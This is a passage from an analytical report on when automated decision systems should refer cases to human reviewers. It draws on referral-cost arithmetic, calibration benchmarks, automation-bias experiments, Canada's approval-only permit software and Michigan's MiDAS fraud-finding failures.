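The reply does weaken one piece of evidence that Wang and colleagues rely on, a 2018 experiment in which people with little or no legal expertise predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. The participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, feedback that judges hardly ever get. In experiments without it, people did considerably worse.

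Comparing a tool with the person it would replace is a convincing reply to complaints about accuracy, since an inaccurate tool may still be better than an even less accurate person. It is a weaker reply to the complaint that nobody can challenge the result, because a defendant can at least argue with a judge. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, points out that whether people accept authority depends not only on performance but also on reasons they can follow and a real chance to contest a decision.

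The reply also assumes that somebody has to make a forecast. Narayanan argues that traditional hiring interviews aren't very effective either, and that for many jobs, beyond checking basic qualifications, there may be no good way to tell who will perform well. This supports choosing at random among qualified applicants as much as it supports buying software. Wang and colleagues suggest such lotteries for some scarce opportunities and simple published criteria for others.

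### Ambiguity and risk in business decisions

Companies face a similar question without the law on discretion. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), from a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sorts business decisions by ambiguity, which is how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, which is how much a wrong answer matters and how hard it is to reverse. Its examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company with more than 50 AI agents:

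| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Example | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | Selecting customers for a marketing campaign | AI, while a person watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low | High | Upgrading a customer's plan | AI within strict limits, while people handle exceptions |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Producing ideas for a campaign | AI suggests, and people choose |
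| Strategic | High | High | Balancing demand and capacity in the network | People, using AI analysis |

The second row differs most from ordinary caution because it allows automation even when mistakes are expensive. One NZ required that its agents never get a customer's price wrong, tried them on small groups of customers first, and gave each agent a named owner. The agents now resolve more than 60% of the questions customers ask in its app.

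The matrix draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies, so it shows how managers think about these choices but doesn't test whether the choices work. It also gives no way to measure ambiguity. The officers' disagreement over the same files would be a reasonable first measure, since a manager who calls a decision clear-cut may never have asked two members of staff to make it separately.

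Its definition of high risk refers to financial, operational or reputational impact, which a company could easily read as impact on itself. A retailer that wrongly refuses a €900 refund for a broken sofa loses nothing unless the customer complains, so it might class the refusal as routine. The retailer should also consider the customer's loss when it rates the risk.

A decision can also move from one row to another as a company gives its agents more to do. One NZ's marketing staff first used agents to write material that people checked before it went out. They are now developing agents that run whole campaigns and adapt them to customers' behaviour. MIT CISR classes this use as high-risk, although the company is still doing the same kind of marketing.

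## Which exceptions to send to a person

An exception is a case that the system should hand to a person instead of deciding itself. One NZ's agents, for example, leave plan upgrades to staff. A company that refers too few cases lets avoidable mistakes through, but one that refers too many pays for reviews that change nothing and makes customers wait longer for the same answer.

### The referral rule

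Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace research on this choice back to C. K. Chow, who in 1957 studied machines that could decline to answer. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, declining has a fixed price, and the machine should decline whenever the expected harm of answering is higher than that price. But an officer who takes over a case can also get it wrong, so a benefits agency has to compare two totals:

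cost if the system decides = system's error probability × harm

cost if an officer decides = review cost + officer's error probability × harm

The officer's total is lower, and the agency should refer the case, when:

system's error probability − officer's error probability > review cost ÷ harm

If a review costs €20 and an error does €5,000 of harm, a review is worthwhile only when the system's chance of error exceeds the officer's by more than 0.4 percentage points. So if officers get 10% of a certain kind of case wrong, the agency should refer such a case to them when the system's chance of error exceeds 10.4%. The €1 that the system costs doesn't affect this threshold, because the system examines every case anyway.

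The margin depends heavily on how much harm a mistake does. It is 20 points when a mistake does €100 of harm. When a mistake does less than €20 of harm, the margin is over 100 points, so no such case would be worth referring to a person.

Some very uncertain cases are also not worth referring, because a person would do no better. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to the limits of a model's knowledge from uncertainty due to randomness in the world. A loan officer can phone an employer about an unclear payslip, but can't find out whether the borrower will fall ill next year.

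Suppose the agency's system flags 20,000 of its 200,000 renewals as doubtful and would get 30% of those wrong. Officers find them hard too, but get only 10% wrong:

| Renewals | Number | Errors if the system decides | Errors if officers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 6,000 (30%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| Not flagged | 180,000 | 4,000 (2.2%) | 6,000 (3.3%) |
| All | 200,000 | 10,000 (5%) | 8,000 (4%) |

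If officers decide the flagged cases and the system decides the rest, they make 6,000 errors in total. The system costs €0.2 million to run, the reviews cost €0.4 million, and the errors do €30.0 million of harm. The total of €30.6 million is far below the €44.0 million for officers alone and the €50.2 million for the system alone.

Referral is not always the best option, though. In the earlier comparison, the officers with checking software made only 4,000 errors, at a total cost of €24.4 million. Referral costs less than this only if each error does less than €1,900 of harm.

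Doubtful cases may also take longer than average. If the 20,000 include all 10,000 unusual renewals that take three hours each, the reviews cost about €2.1 million and the total rises to €32.3 million. Each three-hour review costs about €195, so the margin for referring one of those cases is 3.9 points instead of 0.4.

### Learning when to defer

The rule needs two error probabilities for each case, and an agency usually starts with only averages. Methods called learning to defer estimate these probabilities from past cases for which the organisation has the file, the expert's answer and the right answer. In the version that Mou and colleagues build on, the software scores every possible answer plus one extra option, "defer". Training rewards a high score for the right answer in every case, but rewards a high score for "defer" only in cases the expert got right. Once trained, the software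 hands a case to the expert when "defer" gets the highest score. With ideal training, this happens exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the software.

This is the referral rule when the reviewer is free. Other methods add a fee for review, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) proves that one of them is equivalent to Chow's rule. In one test in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026), the software consulted experts on every case when they were free, on 39.9% of cases at a fee of 1.6 on the study's scale, and on none at a fee of 6.4. At that fee, always consulting them would have cost more than twice as much as never consulting them.

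An expert's error rate can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. The time of day may therefore affect whether a case is worth referring, so their own method takes account of whether the expert's recent answers were right. It was more accurate than standard methods at classifying photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts in these tests were simulated. A benefits agency would find this method harder to use because it may not learn for months whether an officer's decision was correct.

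### Sharing out limited staff

Staff may not have time for every case that the rule would refer. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, worked out how to divide a fixed amount of doctors' time. They used photographs of the back of the eye, which show signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. Their method works like this:

1. Train a model to diagnose the photographs.
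2. Train another model to predict where the diagnosis will be wrong, and a third to predict where doctors will be wrong, using photographs on which doctors disagreed.
3. For each photograph, subtract the machine's predicted error from the doctors' predicted error, and rank the photographs by the result.
4. Give the machine the photographs on which it has the largest advantage, and divide the doctors' time equally among the rest.
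5. Repeat with different cut-offs to find the one that produces the fewest errors.

Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of the photographs, and the machine alone on about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them in the best way lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Doctors were more reliable than the machine on only about 5% of the photographs, but automating the easy ones also let several doctors look at each hard one.

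Cases should be ranked by the difference between the system's error rate and the person's, not just by how unsure the system is. Suppose an officer has time to review one more file. On the first, the system has a 40% chance of error and the officer 38%. On the second, the system has a 20% chance and the officer 5%. The system is less sure about the first file, but reviewing it would reduce the chance of error by only 2 percentage points, compared with 15 for the second.

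Still, Raghu and colleagues found that using the machine's uncertainty to choose which cases to send to doctors worked better than relying on doctors alone or the machine alone. They measured uncertainty as m × (1 − m), where m is the machine's estimated probability of disease, so it is highest when m is 0.5. This score picked out 35% of the photographs on which the machine made no errors, and the full method picked out 44%. Even a hospital that considered a machine's mistake much worse than a doctor's might automate those, although the machine's true error rate on them may still be above zero.

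The researchers got much better results when they ranked the photographs by actual error rates instead of predicted ones. They suggest that improving how cases are chosen for human review might now help more than improving the diagnosis. This choice also affects how to build the model, since *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* shows that a model trained to decide every case may not be the best one for deciding only some of them.

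### What triggers a referral

Most organisations don't estimate two error rates for every case. They use simpler signs that a person might do better:

| Trigger | Example at the benefits agency | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The system gives its answer an 80% chance of being right | The 80% may be wrong |
| Unfamiliar input | A claimant is paid in a currency that appears in none of the training files | The software may not notice that the case is unusual |
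| High stakes | A claimant would lose their home if the payment stopped | The agency may not know who is in this position |
| Contradictory evidence | Travel data suggest the claimant is abroad, but payroll records show a job at home | Two sources can agree and both be wrong |
| A person's request | A claimant asks for an officer | Those who most need help may not ask |
| Adverse outcome | The system proposes to stop a payment | It misses people who are wrongly paid |

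High stakes justify referring a case to a person only if that person is likely to improve the decision. The World Economic Forum's guide recommends keeping a person in the loop when human judgement can significantly improve the result, such as when software suggests a price for a million-dollar commodity bid. Higher stakes shrink the margin in the referral rule almost to nothing, but they don't make the reviewer more accurate.

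A claimant's request for an officer is different because the claimant may know something that isn't in the file. If the system has confused them with a relative, for example, their saying so is new evidence, regardless of the system's confidence.

The case for referring adverse outcomes is that a wrongful stop does more harm than an overpayment. At the earlier figures of €5,000 and €500, the margin is 0.4 points for a proposed stop and 4 points for a proposed payment. The agency's software normally stops payments in 10% of renewals, so sending all of them to officers would cost about €400,000 a year.

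If each of the six triggers caught a different 5% of renewals, the agency would refer 60,000 cases a year and pay €1.2 million for the reviews. The agency could test each trigger by having the system and an officer separately decide a few hundred of the cases that trigger catches, then checking the answers carefully. A trigger is useful if the officer's error rate is lower than the system's by more than the margin.

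### When software can only approve

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada applies the adverse-outcome trigger strictly. Its software can approve an applicant's eligibility for some permits, but only an officer can refuse an application, according to the department's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* (2023).

International Experience Canada is a programme that lets people aged 18 to 35 from partner countries travel and work in Canada. Since November 2023, software has sorted their work-permit applications using fixed rules that officers devised, with no AI. It approves eligibility in routine cases. An officer still makes the final decision on these cases after checking whether the applicant is admissible to Canada, which can involve police certificates and medical exams. Officers assess the other applications in full.

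Wrong approvals seem to be very rare. IRCC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus* describes a test on past applications. Officers had approved all 37,197 of the 2019 applications that the software would have passed, and all but five of the 34,232 from 2022. The five refusals may have had nothing to do with eligibility.

The software is much worse at finding everyone who deserves approval. Officers also approved 81% of the remaining applications from 2019 and 87% of those from 2022. In both years, about 48% of the people who eventually got a permit would have needed a full assessment by an officer.

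Nationality has a large effect on which applicants need an officer. In a test on 21,411 applications from 2023, the software passed 52% of the applicants from Chile and 49% of those from Japan, but none of the 2,195 from South Korea or the 922 from Taiwan. Applicants from those two places need a medical exam before approval, and an officer has to process it. IRCC therefore attributes the difference to the entry requirements, not the software.

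That explains the difference but doesn't remove it. With automation, an existing requirement now prevents some nationalities from benefiting from the fast route. IRCC expects processing times to fall for everyone because officers will have more time, and notes that it controls how the gains are distributed. For example, it could assign the freed officers to the slower group.

The 2023 test also passed 35% of men and 30% of women. IRCC suggests that more women may work with children or elderly people, which can require extra checks. The gap almost disappears in the data from 2019 and 2022, so it may not be a lasting effect of the rules.

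Officers could also treat the two groups differently once they know how the software sorted them. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* warns that they might check pre-approved applicants less strictly. IRCC also recognises that they might refuse more applicants in the slower group. It doesn't tell officers the sorting rules, and staff fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week. An increase in refusals could still be hard to detect, because the slower group's refusal rate was already 19% in one year and 13% in the other. IRCC could check more rigorously by hiding the software's result from officers for some applications and comparing their decisions.

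Approval-only automation prevents the software from refusing anyone on its own. In the benefits example, the more accurate system wrongly stopped 4,500 payments and overpaid 1,500 people. With approval-only automation, an officer would see all 4,500 cases before anyone lost money, but the agency would still overpay the 1,500. In a programme with limited places, approving some people faster could also make others miss out.

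IRCC is also applying the idea to study-permit extensions. Immigration News Canada describes a model, disclosed in November 2025, that uses advanced analytics to approve eligibility in routine cases. With fixed rules, IRCC can explain why every South Korean applicant needs an officer, but a model that learned from past approvals could put a group in the slow queue for reasons that nobody chose.

### Whether systems know when they are unsure

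Several of these triggers depend on the system recognising doubtful cases. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

Suppose the agency's system flagged 20,000 renewals at random. The system would get 5% of them wrong and officers would get 4% wrong, so referral would remove only 200 errors. The total cost would be €49.6 million, which is more than the cost of using officers for everything. To do better than officers alone, the officers' error rate on flagged cases must be at least 6.6 percentage points lower than the system's.

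Leading language models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer when they lack the relevant knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, introduced a test of both factual knowledge and this willingness to decline, using 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The company's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

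Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Its October article, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These are among the strongest models available, so high capability doesn't guarantee that a model will say when it is unsure.

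A 59% rate means that, of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it answers 59% wrongly and declines the rest. Suppose a model with that rate answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. It gives about 12 wrong answers and declines 8 questions, so 13% of the answers it gives are wrong. A second model answers only 70 correctly but has a 4% rate. It gives about one wrong answer and declines 29 questions, so fewer than 2% of its answers are wrong. If staff can handle 29 referrals in every 100 cases, the second model may be the better choice. However, the test measures factual recall, and an agency would give the model a claimant's file to read, so the agency should run its own test on real cases.

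Some newer products are built to provide the probabilities that referral needs. "Decision models" choose from a fixed list of options and give a probability for each. Artificial Analysis (2026) now ranks them with a score that rewards calibration as well as accuracy. For each question, the score is:

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here, p is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer, and c is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores 37.5 if the model was 50% confident, but 9.5 if it was 90% confident. Artificial Analysis explains that the score equals the average payoff, across every possible confidence threshold, from answering when the model's confidence is above the threshold and sending the question elsewhere when it is below.

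The best decision models scored 73 out of 100 in November 2026. A perfectly calibrated model that was 68% sure of every answer would also score about 73 by this formula, although 15% of the overall index measures whether rewording a question changes the answer. The tests are deliberately hard. One counts a document, such as a résumé or an invoice, as correct only if the model answers all 15 questions about it correctly.

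Even good probabilities are of little use with the wrong threshold. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, reports that people often leave the cut-off at its default of 0.50 without checking whether that suits their task. In a yes-or-no decision, the preferred answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so an agency that used 0.50 as its referral threshold would refer almost nothing. Where officers err 10% of the time, the agency should refer any case in which that probability is below 89.6%.

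Consistent overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. If audits show that the system is right only 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, the agency can treat 95% as 85%. If the agency only needs to pick the 20,000 most doubtful cases, the exact figures don't matter as long as the order is right. But if the system reports the same confidence for unreliable answers as for reliable ones, no adjustment will separate them, and the agency has to rely on other triggers.

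### Withholding a decision when the evidence is thin

An organisation can also check whether the evidence supports a decision, regardless of the model's confidence. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested this on 540 model-written answers to interview questions for software, customer support and operations jobs. Some answers showed the required skill, some showed bad practice and some left out the information needed to judge. Each came in three wordings.

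The full method assessed every answer against three criteria. It recommended rejection if the answer showed bad practice on any of them, and recommended advancing the candidate only if the answer showed good practice on all three. In all other cases it deferred the decision. This distinguishes a candidate who didn't mention a skill from one who showed they lack it. The software also had to support its assessment with words that appeared in the answer. If three wordings with the same meaning didn't all lead to the same recommendation, it deferred all three.

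Alsayed compared this with simpler versions on 216 answers held back for the final test:

| Method | Answers decided | Answers deferred | Decisions that differed from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the criteria | 154 | 62 | 3 (1.95%) |
| Evidence rules | 200 | 16 | 9 (4.50%) |
| Evidence rules and quotation check | 195 | 21 | 8 (4.10%) |
| Full method, including the wording check | 184 | 32 | 7 (3.80%) |

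Compared with the evidence rules alone, the full method deferred 16 more answers and avoided two disagreements. If a reviewer charged €20 an answer and made no mistakes, avoiding each disagreement would cost €160. That is cheap if a wrong recommendation would keep a good candidate from getting a job, but it doesn't show that the full method is the best choice. The simple average had the fewest disagreements, though it deferred almost twice as many answers.

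The wording check was especially unreliable. In the final test it deferred 11 extra answers, 10 of which already matched the reference. In an earlier round it deferred 26, of which 11 disagreed with the reference. The reviewer would have cost about €47 per disagreement removed in the earlier round and €220 in the final test. All 10 apparently needless deferrals happened because the software advanced two wordings and reached no decision on the third.

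The study can't show whether any of these methods would improve hiring, because it had no real applicants and its reference decisions relied mostly on the same family of models that wrote the answers. The evidence rules went wrong mainly on answers written to be incomplete, which accounted for seven of their nine disagreements with the reference decisions. In six of those seven, the software advanced a candidate when the reference decision did not. A benefits agency could face the same problem with missing payslips, which don't establish whether a claimant is entitled to the money.

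### Who gets referred

Referring uncertain cases to a person can affect some groups more than others. A model often has less data about people from under-represented groups, so it tends to be less certain about them. Sargeant and colleagues give the example of a lender that withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. Two applicants might be equally likely to repay, but the one from the under-represented group is more likely to wait longer and to depend on an individual officer's judgement.

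Suppose 20,000 of the agency's claimants belong to such a group. The system flags 28% of them and 8% of the other 180,000:

| | Claimants | Flagged | Average added wait if a review takes six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller group | 20,000 | 5,600 (28%) | 1.7 weeks |
| Everyone else | 180,000 | 14,400 (8%) | 0.5 weeks |

The smaller group makes up 10% of claimants but 28% of referrals. This can happen without anyone intending it, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

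A system that is well calibrated overall may also be overconfident about one group. If it reports 92% confidence but is right only 80% of the time for that group, those cases stay above the 89.6% threshold and no officer sees them. The group then has a low referral rate and a high error rate. The low referral rate alone would look like good treatment, so the agency should also check the accuracy of unreferred decisions for each group.

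Sargeant and colleagues propose that a lender show its officers every prediction and flag the uncertain ones in yellow. They argue that this is easier to defend under British equality law than withholding the uncertain predictions, partly because applicants from every group would still get a decision informed by the model. They accept that flagging may not lead to better decisions. Their argument is a legal analysis of hypothetical cases in credit and criminal justice, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect on any group.

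Being referred isn't necessarily a disadvantage. In the benefits example, officers get 10% of the flagged cases wrong and the system would get 30% wrong, so referral protects the smaller group from many mistakes. If the agency flagged only 8% of that group to make the rates equal, it would leave about 4,000 of the group's doubtful cases to the system, which would lead to about 800 more wrong decisions at the same error rates. It would be better to keep paying people while they wait for an officer and to collect more data on the cases that are hard for the system.

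## Whether human review catches the errors

Referring doubtful cases helps the benefits agency only if officers decide those cases for themselves. An officer who can see the system's answer may just accept it. If officers do this in half of the 20,000 flagged renewals, those 10,000 cases keep the system's 30% error rate and produce 3,000 errors. The other 10,000 produce 1,000 errors at the officers' 10% rate. With the 4,000 errors in the unflagged cases, the total is 8,000 instead of 6,000, and officers working without the system would also make 8,000.

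If a is the share of flagged cases in which officers just accept the answer, then:

total errors = 6,000 + 4,000 × a

At a = 1 the agency makes 10,000 errors, the same number as the system alone, and has spent €400,000 on reviews that changed nothing. At a = 0.5 the arrangement still costs less than using officers for everything (€40.6 million against €44.0 million, counting harm), but the agency could no longer claim that it makes fewer mistakes.

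Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two resulting errors: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice, often because of earlier false alarms.

### What people and AI achieve together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most human review. The differences below are in standard deviations, which makes it possible to compare experiments that scored performance differently:

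| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 |
| Together, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI's help than without it, but often worse than the AI alone. An organisation that promises a human check is relying on people to improve the AI's results, which they tended to do only on tasks where they were already better than the AI.

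One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

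This is encouraging for the agency's flagged cases, where officers make far fewer mistakes than the system. In the unflagged cases, the system is slightly better than the officers, so asking them to review every case could do harm. But only three of the experiments tested a fixed division of work between people and AI, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. Results also varied widely, and most of the experiments used older kinds of AI.

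Trials with language models have found something similar. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a later trial gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. In both cases they did better than with conventional resources, but still not clearly better than the AI alone.

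### Easy questions and hard questions

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

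Caseworkers without help got 49% right. The most accurate chatbots raised this by 27 percentage points, and even the least accurate raised it by 8. To see whether caseworkers caught the mistakes, Gosciak and colleagues looked at the 35 questions on which some of them had received a wrong suggestion:

| Question | Right with no suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Right after a wrong suggestion |
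|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |

Wrong advice did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers could have answered unaided. The table also gives a rough idea of how accurate a chatbot must be before it helps:

break-even accuracy = loss from wrong advice ÷ (loss from wrong advice + gain from correct advice)

To help caseworkers, the chatbot has to be right just over 80% of the time on easy questions but only about one time in six on hard ones, because caseworkers get few of the hard ones right on their own. The 80% figure is especially rough, since only four of the 35 questions were easy. Still, an agency should check how often its system is wrong on simple cases before it shows officers a suggestion for each one.

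The caseworkers could hardly tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between how accurate they thought a chatbot was and its actual accuracy was 0.04. They also rejected a lot of good advice, and got only 65% of the hard questions right even when the suggestions were always correct.

These were difficult conditions for catching errors. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, and they typically spent 37 seconds on a question with a suggestion and 38 seconds on one without. An officer with the policy manual and more time might catch more errors.

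Sources don't always help, though. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions. They then saw an AI system's answers, with passages from textbooks and guidelines, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

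In 48 of the decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. No source could really have supported a wrong answer, but a passage about the right disease or drug could appear to. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the passages to test their effect directly. Even so, anyone who plans to make review safe by adding citations should test whether reviewers use them to check the answer or just find them reassuring.

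### Novices and experts

Experience seems to help reviewers catch an AI's errors, but not enough to rely on. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's advice was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Inaccurate advice overturned a correct first judgement about 7% of the time. Experts who had more experience, or who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

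Years of experience made little difference to the SNAP caseworkers' accuracy, perhaps because experience in a job doesn't necessarily bring expertise in the specific question under review. Only 4% of them said they were very familiar with the material, since they have to cover many benefits besides SNAP. An organisation that describes its reviewers as experienced should therefore say what they have experience in.

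Teaching people about AI does not ensure that they catch its errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT on six fictitious cases. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice available to some of the physicians, and those physicians had significantly lower diagnostic scores than the others.

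*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the best result for reviewers, from a trial with 5,264 observations. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists harmfully adopted its error in only 12. They could examine the tissue themselves, whereas an officer checking a benefits claim may have only the data the software used.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

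Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), the state wanted to make the agency more efficient, reduce fraud and raise revenue. The agency used MiDAS to look for people who had worked while claiming unemployment benefits, in cases going back as far as 2007.

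Michigan's agency often had only the total wages an employer had reported for a quarter, so it averaged them over the weeks. Australia's Robodebt scheme later made the same mistake with yearly income. Michigan went further by treating an apparent overlap between wages and benefits as fraud, which requires intent.

The penalty was 400% of the disputed amount, the highest in the United States according to an account published by the Maryland General Assembly. A person accused of wrongly claiming $2,000 could face an $8,000 penalty. The state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds, and refer them for prosecution if they did not pay.

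Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup until 7 August 2015. The following year, a state review of some of the cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency then went through every case in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the person had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results:

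| Who made the finding | Cases | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Decisions were reversed about half as often when staff took part, which is the usual argument for keeping a person involved. But investigators still failed to catch almost 10,000 unfounded accusations of fraud.

The table can't show how many errors the investigators caught, because it leaves out the people they cleared. Suppose 85 of every 100 accusations that reached them were false, as in the fully automated group, and they upheld all 15 true ones. For 44% of the upheld findings to be wrong, they must have upheld about 12 false accusations and thrown out the other 73, which would be very good work. But if the software tended to refer its stronger cases, and only 44 of every 100 were false to begin with, the investigators could have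 upheld every accusation without catching any errors.

Michigan's recheck of its fraud cases provides better evidence of what staff missed. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had rechecked 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of the reversals. As with Robodebt, anyone who accepted the averaged figures would have found nothing wrong. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. Without the wage-averaging reversals, the agency would have reversed about 13% of the cases.

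A reversal did not always mean that the person had been owed the money. The agency says that in most of these cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. It was refunding more than $20.8 million in August 2017, and the people accused later won a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years. A 2017 agreement in a federal lawsuit confirmed that fraud findings would no longer be automatic, and only trained staff now make them.

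### Recruiters who see only the shortlist

MiDAS had an official stage at which investigators looked at some cases. Employers may believe their recruitment process has such a stage when it doesn't. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, talked to over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. In *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), the ICO concluded that many of them were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, which is a legal term. Many had classed their tools as only supporting a recruiter's decision.

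The ICO's *Key findings* page describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Two recruiters who spent a full week on nothing else would have about 27 seconds for each application. They could much more easily let software score everyone and read only the top applications themselves, but then nobody would consider the people it ranked lower. The ICO found the conflict between efficiency and real human involvement most noticeable when employers rejected candidates.

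The employers volunteered, and the ICO did not audit them or study what happened to applicants. Its findings therefore don't show what share of British employers do this or how many good candidates they lose. Volunteers may well be more careful than average, though, so the problem could be worse at other employers.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. Police in London, for example, thought that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people whom the tool recommended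 releasing.

If oversight doesn't work, a rule that requires it can be worse than no rule, because it makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS risk scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them. If they do change some sentences, the court needed to ask whether the scores were good enough to do so.

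Oversight rules also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Officers took responsibility for the result, although the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

Green would let an agency adopt a high-stakes system with human oversight only if it first justified the system in writing. The agency would have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and provide evidence that people can oversee the system and make better decisions with it. That evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The public would review the report, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. After adopting the system, the agency would keep monitoring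 how staff used it.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that assisted people usually do better than people alone, which is a good reason to adopt some systems even if their reviewers miss many errors. An agency can test directly whether people do better with a system's help, but an improvement would not show that reviewers protect people from the system's mistakes. Oversight can sometimes work, though. Green also cites an evaluation of the Allegheny child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many of its errors.

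Delay is a more serious objection. While an agency runs experiments and waits for approval, its officers go on making 8,000 errors a year. But a basic test need not take long. For about €8,000, the agency could have officers review 400 old renewals with known answers, 100 of them with a wrong recommendation. Public approval would take longer, and seems easiest to justify where a wrong decision has severe consequences and is hard to undo. Green limits the proposal to high-stakes uses.

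Green also shares the earlier objection to facial recognition, that fewer errors would not make an unjust use acceptable.

### Designing a review that works

In Sweden's MASAI trial, which Sánchez also describes, 105,934 women had either AI-supported breast screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%, with no loss of specificity. This is strong evidence that people and AI working together in a real service can get better results and save staff time. The results don't show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

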